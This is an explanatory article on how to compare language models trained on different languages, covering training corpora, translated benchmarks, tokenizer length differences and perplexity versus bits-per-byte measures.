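# Measuring the capabilities of language models trained mainly on non-English text

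## Training languages, testing languages and what a capability score claims

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. By predicting one token after another, the model can produce whole answers, essays and computer programs. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports that the larger version of its V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

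Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Comparing models this way is harder when they were trained on different languages or have to answer in different languages. Published estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones rely on such comparisons, and people cite those estimates in arguments over export controls.

### How developers train a model

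Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a corpus, the body of text it trains on, and after each batch adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A corpus can run to trillions of tokens because nobody has to label the text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

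Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. The developer shows the model good answers to instructions, has it learn from pairs of better and worse answers, or rewards it for solving problems with checkable results. One unusually well-documented example is the Japanese model LLM-jp-4. According to *Release of New Japanese LLMs*, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), its developers used about 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 1.2 trillion for an intermediate stage that mixed in synthetic material such as instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on 22 Japanese and English instruction datasets.

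The late stages of training alone can change scores a lot. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in 2026, it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models, called the increase in scores "somewhat astounding". Because the two models share a base model, the languages used in pretraining cannot explain the difference between them.

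"Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese models Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4. Outsiders can test an open-weight model in any language, but they cannot read its training text, which does not come with the weights.

### Benchmarks, MMLU and MMMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of the best known is MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI later released MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages.

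In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba ran both tests on five base models under the same procedure. The largest Qwen3 model scored 87.81% on MMLU and 86.70% on MMMLU. Llama 4 Maverick, from the American company Meta, scored 85.16% and 83.09%. Working outside English probably explains part of the drop (1.1 points for Qwen3, 2.1 for Llama), but translation errors would also lower scores, and an average over many languages doesn't show which languages had lower scores. Differences this small can still change a ranking. Llama 4 Maverick scored just above Qwen2.5-Plus, an older Alibaba model, on MMLU and just below it on MMMLU.

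A score measures performance on particular questions, in a particular language, under particular prompts and settings. Readers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it.

### Which models train mainly on non-English text

If "mainly non-English" means more than half the corpus, whether a corpus qualifies can depend on how one counts. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) documents an earlier corpus from the LLM-jp group that, as used in training, was about 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English and 5.5% computer code, with traces of Chinese and Korean. Non-English text makes up about 52% of this corpus if code is excluded, but just under half if code is included. The Japanese share was that high only because the researchers repeated some of the Japanese text; without the repeats, it would have been nearer 36%.

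The same group's newest model was trained mostly on English, even though its developers chose the mixture for Japanese performance. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) calculates that sampling all the collected data in proportion to its size would have given 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The developers then compared 13 mixtures on Japanese tasks, using small training runs of 400 billion tokens each and giving some sources up to eight times the weight of others. After a later revision to strengthen mathematics and code, the final sampling rates work out at roughly 71% English, 15% Japanese and 11% code over the whole of pretraining. The search was informal and covered few options, so it doesn't prove that a more Japanese mixture would have done worse.

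The limited supply of Japanese text seems to be much of the reason. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 35 models, lists a still earlier LLM-jp model trained on 260 billion tokens, half of them Japanese. From that model to LLM-jp-4, the Japanese share fell to 15%, while the amount of Japanese text in training rose about twelvefold, to some 1.6 trillion tokens. The group had only about 645 billion tokens of Japanese text for LLM-jp-4, so the average passage appeared more than twice in training. A developer with the same amount of Japanese who wants to train on ten trillion tokens has to repeat it still more often or add English. The other half-and-half models in the 2024 comparison were also trained on little text by current standards. Fugaku-LLM, for instance, had 200 billion tokens each of Japanese and English.

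Other developers who publish their mixtures also stay below half:

- Apertus, a Swiss model, covers 1,811 languages. The data tables in *Apertus* (2025) put the multilingual web text at about 41% of the material for the first stage of pretraining and about a third for the last.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives roughly 7% multilingual text across 17 languages. Some of that consists of question-and-answer pairs that a machine generated from English web pages and then translated, so it is Arabic or Japanese in form and English in origin.
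- Kanana-1.5, from the South Korean company Kakao, has more than 10% Korean and otherwise mainly English, according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025).

There is no simple percentage for Motif 3, which is also South Korean, but *Motif 3* (2026) traces about 70% of the model's corpus to the Nemotron datasets, which the American chipmaker Nvidia released.

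For the leading Chinese models, the public record is much thinner.

- Qwen3 (Alibaba): 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen Team describes the subject matter, including code, science, books and synthetic text, but gives no share for any language.
- Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI): 15.5 trillion tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) divides them into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, with no division by language. The team did translate mathematical material from other languages into English, which at least shows the direction of traffic.
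- GLM-5 (Z.ai): 28.5 trillion tokens. The model card, *GLM-5*, has tags for English and Chinese, and the tags carry no proportions.
- DeepSeek V4: DeepSeek's model card describes the pretraining text as publicly available and licensed data. It does not mention a single language.

Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the training text for current Chinese frontier models is in Chinese. Older evidence makes a Chinese majority look doubtful. *ChatGLM* (2024), from Z.ai's predecessor, describes GLM-4's pretraining documents as "mostly English and Chinese" without giving the ratio. In the 2024 comparison, English accounts for 2,170 billion of the 3,100 billion tokens for Yi-1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and half of the 7,000 billion for Qwen2. Some of these counts are estimates, but if they are roughly right, Yi-1.5 trained mainly on English and Qwen2 did not train mainly on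 Chinese.

When developers don't disclose a model's training languages, the mix can be partly inferred from its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) does this using the tokenizer's vocabulary, which reflects which strings were common in the text used to build it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the method estimates that this text was about 33% code and less than 1% Chinese. But the text used to build a tokenizer may not resemble the pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues built the LLM-jp-4 tokenizer from a sample that was about 14% Chinese and Korean, while those languages made up less than 3% of pretraining, so an estimate based on the tokenizer would have overstated their share about fivefold.

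### The corpus, the test and the developer's country

Yi-1.5 is also an example of why a phrase like "a Chinese model's score" is too vague to be useful. Its developer is in China, but about 70% of its corpus is English by the estimate above, and the 2024 comparison was a study of performance in Japanese.

Suppose Yi-1.5 scored below an American model on a Japanese test. Its developer, 01.AI, might have had less computing power or skill, in which case the gap should appear in every language. The training corpus might have contained little Japanese, in which case the gap could vanish in English. Or the test might have had faults that happened to hurt one model more than the other. A ranking by nationality would not separate these causes. An evaluator can change the test language and see what happens to the gap, but only the developer can change the corpus, and outsiders can't inspect it for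 most frontier models.

### Two questions that one score cannot answer

People who ask how good a model is may want to know how well it works in a particular language, for example, whether a Korean hospital will get accurate answers to questions in Korean. Or they may want to know the hardest things the model can do when someone draws out its best performance in whatever language suits it. An official who worries that a model could find flaws in banking software is asking the second question, since an attacker could do the same damage by prompting the model in English.

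A model's performance in language L depends heavily on the developer's choices. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on why models do worse in some languages. Models generally do better in languages with plenty of training data and in languages that resemble those. The survey attributes much of the remaining gap to design choices, such as how the tokenizer divides words and how much text of each language the developer includes, and finds little sign that some languages are inherently harder to model. A model with strong general ability can therefore score poorly in Korean.

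Here is an invented pair of models, with scores on the English and Korean versions of the same test:

| | English | Korean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 75% | 72% | 73.5% |

The hospital should choose B if it will use the model alone. The official should worry more about A, which can evidently solve problems that B can't. A Korean speaker could also get better results from A than its Korean score suggests. If a translation program turned each Korean question into English and mistranslated one in ten, and A got all of those wrong, A would still score 81%, well ahead of B's 72%. The hospital's choice could therefore change if it used the model with a translator.

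The average doesn't settle anything. It puts A ahead by a point and a half, but if Korean counts twice as much as English, B leads by 73% to 70%. The choice of weights has decided the ranking. For the second question the better guide is each model's best score, and even that is only a floor, since some other language or prompt might have drawn out more. (It is not even a floor if the model saw the answers during training.)

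Real models also change rank between languages like this, though rarely so neatly. NII tested LLM-jp-4 on the English and Japanese versions of MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, and used another model, GPT-5.4, as the grader. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model beat gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 7.54 to 7.33 in Japanese and lost to it by 7.79 to 7.85 in English. The English margin is too small to rely on.

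A bigger reversal appears in *Kimi K2 Instruct*, Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K2. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 80.9. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, Llama led by 23.7 to 10.3. Llama also led on the Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, by 53.5 to 50.5, so language may not fully explain the reversal. C-Eval and SimpleQA also call for different kinds of knowledge, which may account for a good part of it.

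## Tokenization: why the same sentence has different lengths in different languages

Developers choose a tokenizer before pretraining starts, and changing it later is cumbersome. The tokenizer determines how many tokens a sentence takes up, and sentences with the same meaning can differ several-fold in token count between two languages. This matters for testing because evaluators often limit the number of tokens in an answer, companies charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once.

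### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm borrowed from data compression. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. BPE works like this:

1. Cut the training text into single bytes.
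2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replace the pair with that token everywhere in the text.
4. Count again, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance.

Suppose the whole training text is "the cat sat on the mat", ignoring spaces. The pair *a, t* occurs three times, more than any other, so *at* becomes a token. The pairs *t, h* and *h, e* are tied with two each. If the tokenizer merges *t, h* next, it then joins *th* and *e* into *the*. After these three merges, the sentence has 10 tokens (*the, c, at, s, at, o, n, the, m, at*), down from 17 letters. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "that" becomes *th, at*.

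The tiny tokenizer in this example has learned nothing about Chinese, so it would cut 猫坐在垫子上 ("The cat sat on the mat") into 18 single bytes. Real tokenizers learn from some Chinese text, but BPE ranks pairs by raw frequency, so if nine-tenths of the text is English, English pairs will take up most of the vocabulary. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares seven tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3.

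Spaces also affect token counts. Most tokenizers don't merge text across a space, so their English tokens can't cover two words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a common sequence of characters can become a single token if the tokenizer was trained on enough Chinese.

### One sentence, four ways of counting

No published count for the cat sentences seems to exist, so the token counts below are invented. The characters and bytes are real.

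| | English | Chinese | Chinese ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 22 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Bytes | 22 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Tokens, tokenizer fitted mostly to English (invented) | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Tokens, tokenizer fitted mostly to Chinese (invented) | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The invented ratios are close to real averages. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, counted tokens in 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Chinese versions took 1.91 times as many tokens as the English ones. With the tokenizer of RoCBert, a Chinese model, English took 2.60 times as many as Chinese. The four tokens in the bottom row also match a current model: Gubler found that Kimi K2's tokenizer averages 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, which comes to about four for six characters. (Kimi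 K2 would probably need far fewer than ten for the English, since recent tokenizers all handle English well.)

### How large the differences are

The tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared in 2023 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, 2.3 times as many in Japanese and 3 times as many in Arabic. Of the languages studied, Shan, which is spoken in Myanmar, needed the most, at 15 times as many as English. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

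Tokenizers built for other languages still encode English efficiently. The French and Vietnamese tokenizers that Petrov and colleagues tested used only 20% more tokens for English than for their own language, probably because documents in other languages contain a lot of English.

Models that read single bytes or characters, instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary, still need much longer inputs for some languages than for others. Petrov and colleagues found differences of more than four times between some pairs of languages. In their data, Shan takes about 4.5 times as many bytes as Yue Chinese for the same content, and about 4.6 times as many characters. Chinese fits a lot of meaning into each character, while Shan writes its diacritics as separate characters.

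The gaps have narrowed in newer tokenizers, at least for languages that developers prioritized. Kimi K2's tokenizer used 42,000 different tokens to encode two megabytes of Chinese, while GPT-2's used 6,500. In Hindi, the average token covers 9.3 bytes in Gemma 3 and 1.7 in GPT-2, so Gemma 3 needs less than a fifth as many tokens for the same text. However, a tokenizer that favours one script is less efficient in others. Averaged over 100 languages, Kimi K2 encodes 3.19 bytes per token, compared with 4.25 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

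Not all published token ratios compare translations. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured tokens per character for 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. Its tables show Qwen2.5 using 2.4 times as many tokens per character in Chinese as in English, though the text gives 1.1. Even the higher ratio doesn't mean that a Chinese translation takes more tokens. The Chinese cat sentence has 27% as many characters as the English one, so at that ratio it would take about 65% as many tokens (2.4 × 0.27).

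### The byte premium

Unlike token counts, byte counts don't depend on a tokenizer. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) defines the byte premium of language A over language B as the number of bytes needed to store a text in A, divided by the number needed for the same content in B. The paper computes it for 1,155 languages relative to English, mostly from translations of the Bible. Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10. Georgian's is 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

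The premiums from their three main collections of parallel text (texts that say the same thing in several languages) agree well, with correlations above 0.9, but individual values are less reliable. Petrov and colleagues' byte counts, which use different translations, put Burmese at 3.51 rather than 5.10.

When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with the standard program gzip, a premium of about 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. Much of the extra length is repetition in the encoding, and a language model can presumably learn to predict a good part of it, so a premium of four does not mean that a language is four times as hard to store or learn.

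These length differences also distort the corpus shares that developers publish, most of which are measured in tokens. If a tokenizer used 2.3 times as many tokens for Japanese as for the same content in English, as GPT-4's did, a corpus that was half Japanese and half English by tokens would be only about 30% Japanese by content. LLM-jp's developers built their own tokenizer with Japanese in mind, so the distortion in their figures should be smaller.

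### How length affects a test score

Suppose an evaluator lets a model write up to 1,000 tokens per question, and working through a problem takes 700 tokens in English. In Italian, the same working would take 1.6 times as many tokens, or 1,120. The model would hit the limit before stating its answer, and the grader would mark the question wrong even though the reasoning was fine.

A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, also limits the input. A 50,000-token English document would come to about 150,000 tokens in Arabic at the 2023 ratio, too many for a model with a 128,000-token window. The evaluator would have to shorten the Arabic document or drop some of the worked examples usually included in the prompt, so the Arabic test would differ from the English one. Spending caps and time limits can also make the tests differ. Petrov and colleagues estimate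 that users of some languages pay at least 2.5 times as much as English speakers for the same task and wait up to twice as long, so a test with a spending cap would allow fewer attempts in those languages.

Token limits can also skew a comparison between two models in the same language. With the invented counts above, one model needs 12 tokens for the Chinese sentence and another needs 4, so the second can write three times as much Chinese under the same cap. This would favour models with a lot of Chinese in their vocabulary, which tend to be Chinese models, on tests with long Chinese answers. It should matter much less in English or in programming. Gubler found that Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss average almost the same number of bytes per token of code, and that even GPT-2 is within about 10% of the newer tokenizers in English.

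A cap on output tokens has almost no effect on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, but it can easily cut off answers to long mathematics problems. Evaluators can mostly avoid this by setting the cap so high that almost no answer reaches it, or they can at least report how many answers were cut off in each language. A higher cap does not reduce the extra cost of testing in languages that need more tokens.

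### Does tokenization make models worse, or only make them look worse?

It probably does both, but the evidence for real harm is mixed, and the extra length may not be the cause.

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) tests three explanations for the known gap in performance between agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build long words from many parts, each with its own grammatical function. Fusional languages, among which the paper counts English, tend to combine several functions in one part. Across 1,989 small single-language models covering 252 languages, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was higher for agglutinative languages, even when the models had trained on equal numbers of tokens.

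One proposed explanation for why language models perform worse on agglutinative languages was that tokenizers cut their words in the wrong places. Arnett and Bergen tested this by measuring how often cuts fell on real boundaries between word parts in 22 languages. Cuts matched these boundaries more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and more accurate cuts were not associated with lower perplexity.

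The study also considered whether tokenizers compress agglutinative languages less well. Those languages took 3.5% more tokens on parallel text, but texts with more tokens did not tend to have higher perplexity. How evenly a text uses the vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, while the type of language explained 10%.

The remaining explanation was that the models had been trained on too little text. Arnett and Bergen tested this on a different set of models, whose developers had scaled the amount of training text in each language by its byte premium. Average perplexity was still higher for agglutinative languages (143.6 against 132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the way a language builds words does not make it harder to learn, and that the gap comes from how people measure and supply training data.

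Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) point out in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that this conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The languages, vocabulary sizes and training data all changed between the tests, and only three languages appeared in all of them. Any of those changes could have shrunk the gap. The p-value of 0.077 misses the usual threshold for significance, but that does not show that the gap is zero. Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexities across languages, since each model is predicting a different text. A cleaner experiment would compare two models with the same language, tokenizer and test, changing only whether the amount of training data is scaled.

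Poelman and colleagues suggest that agglutinative languages might also be harder because more tokens can plausibly come next. Inside words, the average token has about 7.1 different neighbours in Finnish and 2.1 in English. They haven't shown that this causes the higher perplexity.

Across seven models and 11 languages, Chiu found that models scored higher on a translated knowledge test in languages where their tokenizers kept more words whole. The five sizes of Qwen2.5 share a tokenizer, and a tenfold increase in size added 34.9 points in English but only 25.8 in Hindi, where the tokenizer keeps far fewer words whole. This comparison has a similar weakness, because languages whose words are more often kept whole usually also have plenty of training text. The link remained after Chiu controlled for this using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough stand-in for the models'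 actual training data.

Experiments that change only the tokenizer avoid much of this. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, each with a different existing tokenizer. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) ran these models on a wide set of benchmarks. Within a single language, the best and worst models differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points on average. For comparison, the gap between the largest Qwen3 model and Llama 4 Maverick on MMMLU was 3.6 points, though a tokenizer may matter less in models of that size.

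The models still differed in more than their tokenizers. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but because the tokenizers compress text differently, that was 100 gigabytes of text for one model and 471 for another. A bigger vocabulary also adds parameters, and the models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion. Vocabulary size doesn't fully explain the ranking, since three tokenizers with about 256,000 tokens ranked quite differently.

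Lopardo and colleagues then tested 29 measures of a tokenizer, including how well it compresses text, on 159 models to see whether any predicted how good the model would be. None did so reliably across languages, tasks and sets of models, and the strongest overall correlation was 0.27. A high token count in a language is therefore poor evidence that a model is bad at that language.

The effect seems to be concentrated outside English. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models with six tokenizers at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on the same mostly English text. On English tests, the ranking of the tokenizers at the small size poorly predicted their ranking at the large size. After further training on translation between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, the rankings were nearly the same at both sizes, and models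 whose tokenizers needed fewer tokens translated better. The small model with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer had a lower average error score than the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer (8.7 against 9.6), although it had only about a fifth as many parameters (566 million, because of Aya 23's huge vocabulary). The models had barely seen these languages in pretraining, so the result applies best to developers who adapt an English model.

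### Making the lengths more equal

If length itself did the harm, making token counts more equal across languages should help. *Parity-aware* BPE changes how the algorithm chooses each merge. It uses parallel text to find the language that the tokenizer currently compresses worst, then merges the most frequent pair in that language. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) reports that, across 30 languages, this reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.011, where 0 means perfect equality.

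The researchers then trained models of 3 billion parameters and tested them on 13 multilingual benchmarks. With a hybrid tokenizer, which makes half its merges in the ordinary way and has a Gini coefficient of 0.018, the median change in accuracy was +0.19 points, with 14 languages improving and 6 declining. This is weak evidence that the hybrid tokenizer does no harm, and even weaker evidence that it helps, because the models were not much better than guessing on many of the tests (38.4% in Chinese with the ordinary tokenizer, where guessing would get 35%) and the standard errors were mostly between two and five points.

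Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, repeated the comparison in 11 languages, mostly Southeast Asian, using models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same 203 gigabytes of text. Token counts again became much more equal, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.220 to 0.028. But the models using ordinary BPE scored 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than those using the parity-aware version on all six multiple-choice tests, including the multilingual ones. They also scored higher in translation both into and out of English.

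The same study included MYTE, a method that gives each language its own stock of word parts. MYTE split the training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for ordinary BPE, and its model took 300 hours to train instead of 68. That model translated best in both directions but did no better than guessing at choosing the right ending for a story. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they trained every model on 38 billion tokens, so the extra training time is unlikely to explain the translation result.

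## Perplexity and the choice of what to divide by

Researchers can also compare models by measuring how well each one predicts a text. This needs no questions, answer key or grader, so it works even in languages that have no benchmarks. The usual score is perplexity, which is based on an average over tokens. A tokenizer that cuts a sentence into more pieces can therefore improve a model's perplexity even if the model predicts the sentence no better.

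### Bits, cross-entropy and perplexity

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sentence, 1/64. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) expresses this in bits, where each bit stands for a halving. Since 64 is 2⁶, the NLL here is 6 bits. For a text of n tokens:

NLL = −log₂ p(token 1) − log₂ p(token 2, given token 1) − … − log₂ p(token n, given all earlier tokens)

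A lower NLL means better prediction. The NLL in bits is also roughly the size to which a compression program could shrink the text using the model's predictions.

Longer texts have higher NLLs, so people usually divide by the number of tokens. This average is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

cross-entropy = NLL ÷ n

perplexity = 2^(NLL ÷ n)

The three-token sentence has a cross-entropy of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. On one reading, described in the blog post *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a fair four-sided die. Many papers use natural logarithms and report cross-entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), but perplexity is the same either way.

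### One pair of sentences, seven scores

Instead of dividing the NLL by the number of tokens, one can divide it by the length of the text in characters or bytes, which gives bits per character or bits per byte. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) proposes bits per English character, which divides the NLL of a text in any language by the number of characters in its English translation. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024, is the NLL of the English version of a text divided by the NLL of the version in another language, so a score below 1 means that the model predicts the other language less well than English. One can also compare the undivided NLL of a sentence with that of its translation.

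Suppose a model gives 20 bits to "The cat sat on the mat" and 20 bits to its Chinese translation, 猫坐在垫子上. That is a probability of about one in a million for each, so the model predicts the two equally well. The English sentence takes 6 tokens. The Chinese one takes 4 tokens with a tokenizer that suits Chinese, or 10 with one that does not. (The bits and the token counts are invented.)

| Measure | Formula | English | Chinese, 4 tokens | Chinese, 10 tokens |
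|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL per sentence | NLL | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bits per token (cross-entropy) | NLL ÷ tokens | 3.33 | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 2^(bits per token) | 10 | 32 | 4 |
| Bits per character | NLL ÷ characters | 0.91 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Bits per byte | NLL ÷ bytes | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Bits per English character | NLL ÷ characters in the English version | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Information parity | NLL of the English version ÷ NLL | 1 | 1 | 1 |

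Perplexity makes the model look much better at English if the Chinese sentence takes 4 tokens, and much better at Chinese if it takes 10. Bits per byte and bits per character don't change with the tokenizer, but both make the Chinese look worse because it is the shorter sentence. Only the measures that treat the two sentences as the same amount of content give a tie.

The NLL can stay at 20 bits over 10 tokens because smaller pieces are easier to guess. Once a model has seen "elepha", the last two letters add almost nothing to the total. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting a text into finer tokens doesn't change its total information, as long as the split is reversible. It also reports that, in a model that read single bytes, many bytes had a loss close to zero bits, which lowers the average, while the larger losses were near the boundaries between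 chunks of text.

### Comparing two models on one text

Two models can be compared on the same text by dividing both NLLs by the same number, such as the text's length in bytes or characters, since this cannot change which is lower. Bits per byte, bits per character and the undivided NLL therefore all give the same ranking. Perplexity may give a different one, because it is calculated by dividing each model's NLL by that model's own token count.

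Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, measured how much this matters in English. They ran base models from several developers on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Llama 3's tokenizer cut it into 288,768 tokens, Qwen's into 3.5% more, DeepSeek's into 5.7% more and that of Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, into 13.8% more. They then recalculated every perplexity as if each model had used Llama's token count:

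adjusted perplexity = perplexity^(model's token count ÷ Llama's token count)

The adjustment raised DeepSeek V2's perplexity by 8% and that of the smaller Mixtral model by nearly 22%. It also reversed some rankings. Qwen3 30B had a lower perplexity than Llama 3.1 8B before the adjustment (6.26 against 6.40) and a higher one after it (6.68 against 6.40), so the Chinese model's small lead over the American one on this text came from the tokenizer. The test used one public English dataset, which some of the models had probably seen in training.

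Some developers now avoid the problem by default. Marin, an open project that trains language models, describes its method in *perplexity gap analysis*. Two models read the same documents, each with its own tokenizer, and the software spreads each token's loss over the bytes it covers. Marin's developers can then calculate the difference in bits per byte between the models, both overall and for different kinds of text.

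A byte-based unit also lets us compare models that use different tokens. Wang and colleagues compared models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, to models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The perplexities of the two kinds of model could not be meaningfully compared. Measured in bits per byte, the byte models were better at the same number of parameters, but the token-based models were better for the same amount of training computation.

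### Why dividing by bytes only partly corrects for vocabulary

People often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that it isn't, because it is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model that gives every token in its 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability needs log₂ 50,000, or 15.6, bits per token. The English cat sentence has 6 tokens and 22 bytes, so the model needs about 4.3 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and the same 6 tokens, the figure rises to 4.8. An untrained model that reads single bytes needs exactly 8. These scores differ by almost a factor of two, although none of the models has learned any English.

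This happens because a tokenizer learns from text before the model does. Common English strings have become single tokens, so even random guessing over them makes English more likely than gibberish. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, for untrained models on English web text, bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. For tokenizers built on other texts, the best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese the score was still improving at about a million. The way a tokenizer merges text matters too. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which could merge across word boundaries, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English before any model training.

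Trained models often score only one or two bits per byte in total, so a head start this large must shrink during training, though it is unclear how much remains. The undivided NLL has the same head start, since on a single text it equals bits per byte multiplied by a constant.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can remove this problem without creating another. They list three properties that people would like a score to have:

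- Only the true probabilities of the text get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

These requirements conflict. Take two untrained models, A and B, whose tokenizers give texts different probabilities, and suppose that text follows A's probabilities. Someone could build a model with A's tokenizer that gives every text the same probability as B does. A must beat this copy because A has the true probabilities, and the copy must tie with B because they make the same predictions. So A must beat B, even though untrained models are required to tie.

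Bits per byte does not give all untrained models the same score. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would correct this, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores. The unigram-normalized loss, a published alternative, makes a similar correction by comparing each model with the frequencies of its own tokens. A 2024 study supported this metric by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalyzed the study's 56 data points and found that the correlation came almost entirely from mixing small and large models. After they removed the effect of model size, it fell to 0.057.

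Lower bits per byte doesn't reliably mean better answers either, at least when only the tokenizer differs. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models that had the same network layers and training documents but different tokenizers. On four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the correlation between bits per byte and the test score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. (A strong link would be close to −1.) They attribute this to NLL depending on how well a model predicts the form of an answer as well as how well it chooses the right one. On multiple-choice tests, most of the difference between tokenizers was in predicting the form, which doesn't affect accuracy. Large differences in bits per byte may still be informative. The models in this comparison were all small and similar, and a gap between a weak model and a much stronger one would be harder to dismiss.

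### Comparing one model in two languages

When the languages differ, the test texts differ too, so there is no longer a shared text length to divide by. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a single model's loss on Wikipedia text, after a million bytes, ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte across six languages. These figures are hard to compare. Characters take more bytes in some scripts than in others, so the same number of bits per byte is a different number of bits per character in English and in Chinese. The articles also differed between languages, and some may have been easier to predict.

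Perplexity can even rank a model's languages in the wrong order. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) includes a test of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English text. The test used FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professional translators put into about 200 languages. GPT-2's perplexity was 49.8 in English, 32.8 in Chinese, 12.2 in Arabic and 9.5 in Russian, which would make it about five times better at Russian than at English. On a separate grammar test, where guessing would get half the answers right, it scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

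The undivided NLL put the languages in a sensible order. GPT-2's average NLL per sentence was about 143 bits in English and 359 in Russian. Dividing these by the NLL per token gives roughly 25 tokens for an English sentence and 110 for a Russian one. GPT-2's tokenizer cut the Russian into tiny pieces, many of them parts of single letters, and a model needs to know very little Russian to guess the second half of a letter from the first.

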